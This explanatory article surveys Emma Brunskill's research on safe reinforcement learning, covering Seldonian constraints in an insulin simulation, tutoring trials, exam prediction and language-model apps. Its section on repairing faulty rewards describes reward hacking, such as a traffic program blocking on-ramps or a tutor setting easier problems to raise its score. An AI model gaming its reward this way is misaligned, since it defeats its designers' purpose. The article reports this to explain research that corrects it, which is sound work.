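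Her best-known work on this problem appeared in *Science* that November. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) set out a way to design algorithms that respect a safety constraint, a limit on harmful behaviour that the user states in advance. Philip Thomas, by then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, conceived the idea with early guidance from Andrew Barto, and he and Brunskill worked out the formal framework. They had submitted the paper in November 2016, and a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), already used the name "Seldonian" for such algorithms, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories.

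The user chooses a measure of harm, *g*, which is above zero when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a failure probability δ. The designer must then build an algorithm that satisfies:

*Pr(g(policy chosen from the data) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ*

The probability is over possible data sets, so if researchers collected many separate data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a share δ of the resulting policies should break the constraint. The user only has to recognise bad outcomes in the records, for example by marking each day on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and doesn't need to know which policies are dangerous.

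The basic version of the algorithm divides the data in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate that should perform well and pass a statistical test, then runs that test on the other part. If the test gives enough confidence that the candidate satisfies the constraint, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test uses separate data because a candidate chosen for its performance on one set of records will usually look better on those records than it really is.

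Thomas and colleagues first tried Seldonian algorithms on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page explaining the research, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within the researchers' limit of 0.05 points.

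### The insulin simulation

Thomas and Brunskill led the reinforcement learning experiments, which dealt with insulin for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a bolus calculator works out the dose:

*dose = (blood sugar − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrate in the meal ÷ CR*

Someone has to adjust the settings CF and CR for each patient. Suppose the reading is 158, the target is 108 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF at 12.5 and CR at 10, which suited the main simulated patient, the dose is 10 units. With CF at 10 and CR at 8.5, it is about 12 units, and those settings often lowered the same patient's blood sugar too far. Low blood sugar can cause confusion, coma and death.

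The patient was a simulated adult in software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. A doctor was assumed to have given a range for each setting, and the calculator used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. The algorithm had to use the records to choose among 27 narrower ranges, and was allowed a 5 per cent chance of making low blood sugar worse. Because there were so few candidates, it tested all 27 on all the records instead of splitting the data. It applied a stricter standard to each by dividing the 5 per cent among the tests.

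The researchers compared the constrained algorithm with the same algorithm without the constraint, running 200 trials for each amount of data. With few records, the unconstrained version often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low readings twice as heavily as equally distant high ones. The constrained version never did. It found a better policy sometimes after one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, and always after five to six months. The wait was a small disadvantage, since the unconstrained version also needed about 75 days of data before its choices were safe 95 per cent of the time.

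The algorithm had no failures in 200 runs, which is good evidence that its true failure rate in this simulation was below about 1.5 per cent. In tests on ten simulated adults, with 32 runs each, the failure rate also stayed well under 5 per cent. Strictly, the algorithm was only "quasi-Seldonian" because it used Student's t-test, which assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. It used this test because methods without that assumption often need far more data.

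### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm protects the patient only from the harm that the user specifies. While it reduced low blood sugar, it often slightly increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers made high blood sugar the constraint instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every run. This was correct because each of the 27 options either broke the new constraint or lowered the reward.

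The constraint also required only that the new policy be no worse than the old one on average, so it could not rule out a dangerous day or make up for a poor starting policy. The 5 per cent limit applied to each use of the algorithm. If a clinic ran it every month for a year, the chance of at least one harmful change could be as high as 60 per cent. Thomas and his co-authors pointed out this problem and suggested statistical methods that might keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, but left them to future work.

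Finally, the mathematics relies on future days resembling the recorded ones. A patient who takes up running may respond differently to the same dose, and the simulation did not include exercise. The researchers listed such small changes as an open question and called for more realistic simulations before any clinical use. Stanford News reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

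Thomas and his co-authors wrote that the framework does not give machines human values or prevent harm that the user never considered. They presented the algorithms as proofs of principle and argued that the framework was the main contribution, because it moves the work of controlling an algorithm from its users, who may know little statistics, to its designers. UMass Amherst explains that the framework uses a probability because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

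This defence is reasonable for low blood sugar, which doctors can define and measure, but weaker where people disagree about what counts as harm. Several common definitions of fairness, for instance, cannot all hold at once, and the framework leaves the user to choose between them. At a conference that December, some of the researchers presented related algorithms for loans, crime prediction and an online tutorial, this time using real data.

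### Treatment timing, QuizBot and online courses

Brunskill also worked with her Stanford colleagues Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager on deciding when to start a treatment. Their paper *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2020. Timing greatly increases the number of options. With two possible treatments and ten monthly visits, a doctor has 21 possible plans, because either treatment can start at any visit or the patient can go untreated. Few patients in the records will have followed any given plan. In her research summary, Brunskill describes a guarantee for such problems that limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one under consideration. She was then working with Miguel Hernán of Harvard to apply her group's methods to HIV treatment.

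In education, she studied how software presents material as well as the order it chooses. QuizBot, a chatbot she and her co-authors presented in 2019, taught facts through conversation. They compared it with a flashcard program that used the same algorithm to choose questions. People who used the chatbot recalled more, by half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than about 69 per cent of the flashcard group. But people could use the programs as much as they liked, so the chatbot may have helped partly by getting them to practise more.

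For *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020), Brunskill and colleagues tested short psychological exercises on a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses. Earlier studies had found medium to large benefits in a few courses, but the average benefit across many courses can be ten times smaller. The team also found little evidence that machine learning could identify which exercise would suit which student, although personalising Refraction, the fractions game, had produced a gain.

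### Public statements and service

When Rhodes House asked in the 2022 interview whether AI frightened or excited her, Brunskill said she was in awe of its progress but thought it essential to recognise that people could cause harm with it, deliberately or through careless use. She supported short statements on possible harms at the end of research papers, and the ethics and society review that some of her colleagues ran for internal funding proposals. She hoped these efforts, "and thoughtful regulation", would help maximise AI's benefits.

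She did not name a law, say what regulators should require, or mention the danger of people losing control of AI. The *Science* paper had gone a little further, calling the potential for harm, "including catastrophic harm", a pressing concern, but it dealt with harms that a user can specify. In the interview she said more about how rarely organisations working on prenatal care or children's literacy used learning algorithms, which technology companies routinely used to improve websites and keep people watching videos. She had begun looking for partners to change that.

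The University of Washington's computer science school gave Brunskill its Alumni Impact Award in 2020, 20 years after she graduated. In 2023 she was a program co-chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, and helped oversee its selection of papers.

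## The research group and its work today (2024 to 2026)

Brunskill was still an associate professor in June 2026, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, where she is a faculty affiliate. She also holds a courtesy (secondary) appointment at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. According to her homepage, she is an associate director of the Stanford Causal Science Center, and her group belongs to the Stanford AI Lab, to a statistical machine learning group, and to the AI Safety @Stanford centre.

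Outside Stanford, she sits on the board of the International Machine Learning Society, which coordinates ICML, and on the research advisory board of Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons. She was also a 2023 "Scholar in Service". Stanford Impact Labs' *Scholar in Service* describes the role as working with the software company Carnegie Learning to improve middle-school mathematics with AI.

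In 2024, Brunskill gave keynote talks at the Reinforcement Learning Conference and the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning, according to Stanford University. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, elected her a fellow in 2025.

In the 2025–26 academic year, she taught CS 234, on reinforcement learning, and a course called "Counterfactuals: The Science of What Ifs?" A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Off-policy evaluation deals with counterfactual questions.

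### The group

In May 2026, Brunskill's Stanford profile page listed Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and Joy He-Yueya among her doctoral students, Alex Nam as an advisee, and Ge Gao and Zhaoqi Li as postdocs she sponsored. By 29 November, Stanford's *Group* page listed Gao under recent alumni and visitors, along with Matthew Jörke, Ryan Louie and Aishwarya Mandyam.

Many members have had a second adviser who knows the software's intended users or the medium it uses. James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, co-advised Jörke, and Diyi Yang, who works on language technology, co-advised Louie. Chris Piech, who works on computer science education, co-advised Allen Nie, and Nigam Shah, a specialist in medical data, co-advised Scott Fleming.

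The page names 25 former doctoral students and postdocs. Six went on to faculty posts, including Philip Thomas at UMass Amherst, Andrea Zanette at Carnegie Mellon, Shayan Doroudi at the University of California, Irvine, and Louie at Vanderbilt. Eleven went to companies that develop large AI models. Among them, Jörke joined Anthropic, Tong Mu joined OpenAI, Nie and Jonathan Lee joined Google DeepMind, and three others joined Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Rika Antonova, whose master's thesis Brunskill advised, is now a tenured professor at Cambridge.

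### The 2024 tutoring trial

In the Refraction study, the software chose which topic a player saw next. *Reinforcement learning tutor better supported lower performers in a math task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes software that chose how to reply when a child asked for help or made a remark.

The lesson was about volume. As part of a fantasy story, children measured a box of chocolates, worked out how many it held and what they weighed, and decided whether a boat could carry it. A monster in a side panel guided them. When a child typed a message, the program picked one of four kinds of reply: a direct hint, a guided prompt that gave less away, encouragement, or a smiley face. The researchers had written the replies in advance, and they ran the experiment before ChatGPT appeared.

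The program based its choice on eight numbers. Three described the child: school grade, score on an eight-question pretest and score on a questionnaire about mathematics anxiety. The others were the current step of the task, the number of failed attempts at it, and three measures of the wording of the child's latest message. At the end of the lesson the program received a reward:

*reward = questions improved − 0.013 × hints given + 0.1 × replies marked helpful − 8 if the child quit*

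If a child answered three more questions correctly after the lesson, received ten hints and marked two replies as helpful, the reward was 3 − 0.13 + 0.2 = 3.07. Questions that a child got right before the lesson and wrong afterwards did not reduce the reward, because the researchers thought the lesson was very unlikely to cause such slips. The program was therefore optimizing a slightly different measure from the average gain in score that they later reported.

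In the first study, 269 pupils in grades three to five used the guide, and another 70 used a control version with the same mathematics but no story or guide. All took part online because of the pandemic. The program revised its policy 28 times, after every ten or so pupils, and the policy was still changing when the study ended. Pupils' starting scores varied widely, partly because the team added new recruitment sources during the study, and groups of ten were too small to average out these differences.

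For a second study, the researchers wanted a fixed policy. They used weighted importance sampling to choose among 108 ways of training one from the first study's records. The method they chose trained a small neural network to imitate the average behaviour of all the earlier versions. They tested the network on new pupils, who were more racially and geographically diverse than those in the first study and came from areas with lower household incomes.

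The results below leave out pupils who took a test twice. Scores are out of eight.

| | Pupils | Pretest | Post-test | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, control | 68 | 5.46 | 5.89 | 0.44 |
| Study 1, guide | 258 | 4.87 | 5.72 | 0.84 |
| Study 2, control | 18 | 4.06 | 3.83 | −0.22 |
| Study 2, guide | 17 | 3.41 | 4.12 | 0.70 |

Pupils with the guide gained more in both studies, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.2 and p = 0.281). Some pupils had full marks from the start and couldn't improve, which may have limited the control groups' gains more. So the researchers also measured each gain as a share of the possible gain, and again found no significant difference.

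The paper's title refers to pupils who scored between 0 and 2 on the pretest. With the guide, these pupils gained an average of 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second. Part of that gain is probably luck, since some children with very low scores were having a bad day and would have done better the second time anyway. The useful comparison is with low scorers in the control group, who gained less in both studies. But the difference was significant only in the second study (p = 0.013), which had about a dozen low scorers, seven of them with the guide.

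It also stopped being significant when the researchers corrected for having made six comparisons, one for each of three groups of pupils in two studies. Even if the guide made no difference, six independent comparisons would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The first study had 41 low scorers with the guide and should have been more likely to detect a real benefit, although its control group had only about 14.

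There is some reason to take the pattern seriously, because it ran in the same direction in two different populations and earlier research had also found that tutoring software sometimes helps weaker pupils most. Low scorers with the guide rated their engagement at about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.7 in the control groups.

Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from reinforcement learning. The control version had no story, guide or learned policy, and no group had a guide that picked its replies at random. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the story was responsible, because in an earlier study a story with ordinary hints did no better than the plain task. But pupils in that study learned more when people played the chatbot, so any responsive guide might be enough. Pupils also spent longer on the version with the guide. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain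 the pattern, because the extra time was similar for all pupils while only the low scorers seemed to benefit.

To find out what the policy in the second study had learned, the researchers used a technique that divides a neural network's output into contributions from each of its inputs. The pretest and anxiety scores had by far the most influence. On average, the pretest score added 7.5 percentage points to the probability of a direct hint and subtracted 4.2 points from that of a guided prompt, so stronger pupils tended to get direct hints. The anxiety score made both kinds of help more likely and encouragement less likely. Together, the other inputs changed no probability by more than 0.7 points on average. Both scores were available before the lesson began, so the program seems mostly to have assigned each child a style of help at the start. Failed attempts and requests for help apparently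 had little effect on its choices.

Nie and Brunskill (2024) later summarized the group's education research in *Learning2* and called the policy "helpful for initially low performers". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A trial that recruited only low scorers and gave half of them a guide with random replies would be a much better test.

### Predicting exam results from a few hours of use

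The pupils in that trial took their test right after the lesson. Schools usually care more about end-of-year exams, but a program can learn very little if each reward arrives months later. Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024) asked in *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* whether data from a pupil's first few hours with educational software could predict their score on a test taken months later.

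The researchers used records from 739 children in Uganda who were learning to read with games from the charity War Child, 2,644 American pupils using Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor MATHia, and 428 using another mathematics program, iReady. From each pupil's records they calculated up to 26 features, such as the share of problems solved, the number of attempts per problem and the time spent on each. They then tried three standard prediction methods.

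A few hours of data were about as informative as the full records. With three hours of iReady data, the methods explained 37 to 41 per cent of the variation in final scores, compared with 35 to 47 per cent with the whole year's data. In Uganda, the first five hours explained 34 to 40 per cent and the full records only 10 to 20 per cent, so later data can add more noise than information.

A pretest was often a better predictor than the logs. For iReady, pretest scores alone explained 54 to 66 per cent of the variation, and adding data from the first three hours of use barely raised the best figure. The logs would be most useful for pupils with no earlier test on file, such as those who change schools mid-year.

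The predictions are not yet accurate enough to decide which individual children get help. After two hours of MATHia, the model correctly identified 423 pupils who would fail the state test, but it missed about 530 others and wrongly flagged about 150 who passed. Overall, it was correct for about 74 per cent of pupils, compared with about 64 per cent if it had predicted that everyone would pass. When the model flagged a pupil, it was correct about three times in four, so a teacher could reasonably treat a warning as a reason to look more closely, though the absence of a warning means much less.

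### Repairing faulty rewards

If such a prediction were used as the reward for a tutoring program, the program could raise it by setting easier problems, because the share of problems solved was one of the most useful predictors. This would be reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from traffic control, where a program rewarded for the average speed of cars might have them block the on-ramps to a highway.

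Designers usually deal with this by watching what the program does, editing the reward and trying again. Another approach is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer and learn the whole reward from their answers, but this takes a lot of comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors combined the two. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's reward and learns only what to add to it or subtract from it:

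*repaired reward = designer's reward + learned correction*

PBRR first trains a policy on the designer's reward. A person then compares examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, which might be a simple rule or a policy already in use. PBRR learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons, trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

Suppose the designer's reward gives 10 points for a drive that blocks the on-ramp and 6 for ordinary driving. PBRR models the probability that a person prefers the ordinary drive as 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^*d*), where *d* is the other drive's lead in points. With *d* at 4, the probability is about 2 per cent. If the person prefers the ordinary drive, the reward is probably wrong. A correction of −8 for blocking the ramp changes *d* to −4 and raises the probability to 98 per cent.

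Adding eight points to ordinary driving would fit that answer equally well. PBRR tends to subtract points from the behaviour people dislike, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score something too highly. It also tends to leave the reward unchanged where the reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, which gives PBRR a chance to fix other kinds of error.

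Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on simulated problems that other researchers had designed to bring out reward hacking. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach a good policy. They also proved a regret bound for a variant of PBRR, for problems with few enough states to list and rewards of a simple form. But the bound only matches that of an earlier method, up to constant factors, so the evidence that PBRR is more efficient comes from the experiments. A computer generated the preferences in those experiments, using the same formula that PBRR assumes. Real people are less consistent, so PBRR may need more comparisons from them.

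The safety constraints in the 2019 *Science* paper protect only against harms that the user has thought of in advance. PBRR addresses this gap by letting people object to behaviour after seeing it. Unlike the 2019 constraints, however, PBRR doesn't limit the probability that the final policy does harm. It also has to produce the bad behaviour before anyone can reject it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients.

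### Language models

Brunskill's recent work also makes more use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Bloom* (Jörke, Genc and colleagues, 2025), which Landay and Brunskill co-authored, presents a mobile app that encourages physical activity. The app combines a chatbot coach with more familiar features such as goal setting, activity tracking and notifications.

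They tested the app with 54 people over four weeks, assigning some at random to a version without the language model. This is a better comparison than the tutoring trial's because the control group kept the rest of the app. But the study was small. With 27 people in each group, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a health app. The researchers mainly wanted to learn how a language model changes people's experience of such an app, so they could design better ones.

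Stanford University's *Publications* lists three conference papers by Brunskill and her co-authors for 2026, all on language models or AI-generated material. One is *Bloom*, and the others are a field study of AI-generated exams and a randomised study of practice on simulated clients, with more than 90 novice counsellors. *The GPT Surprise*, a 2025 paper she wrote with Nie, Piech and others, found that offering a language model in a very large programming class reduced students' engagement, though it may have improved the exam results of those who used it.

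She still works on her older subjects. OPERA, a 2024 paper she wrote with Nie and others, combines several estimates of how well a new policy would do, as MAGIC does. She has also worked on a study of Khan Academy's effect on mathematics learning and, further from her usual fields, on an experiment in which automated text messages reduced the number of people jailed for missing court dates.
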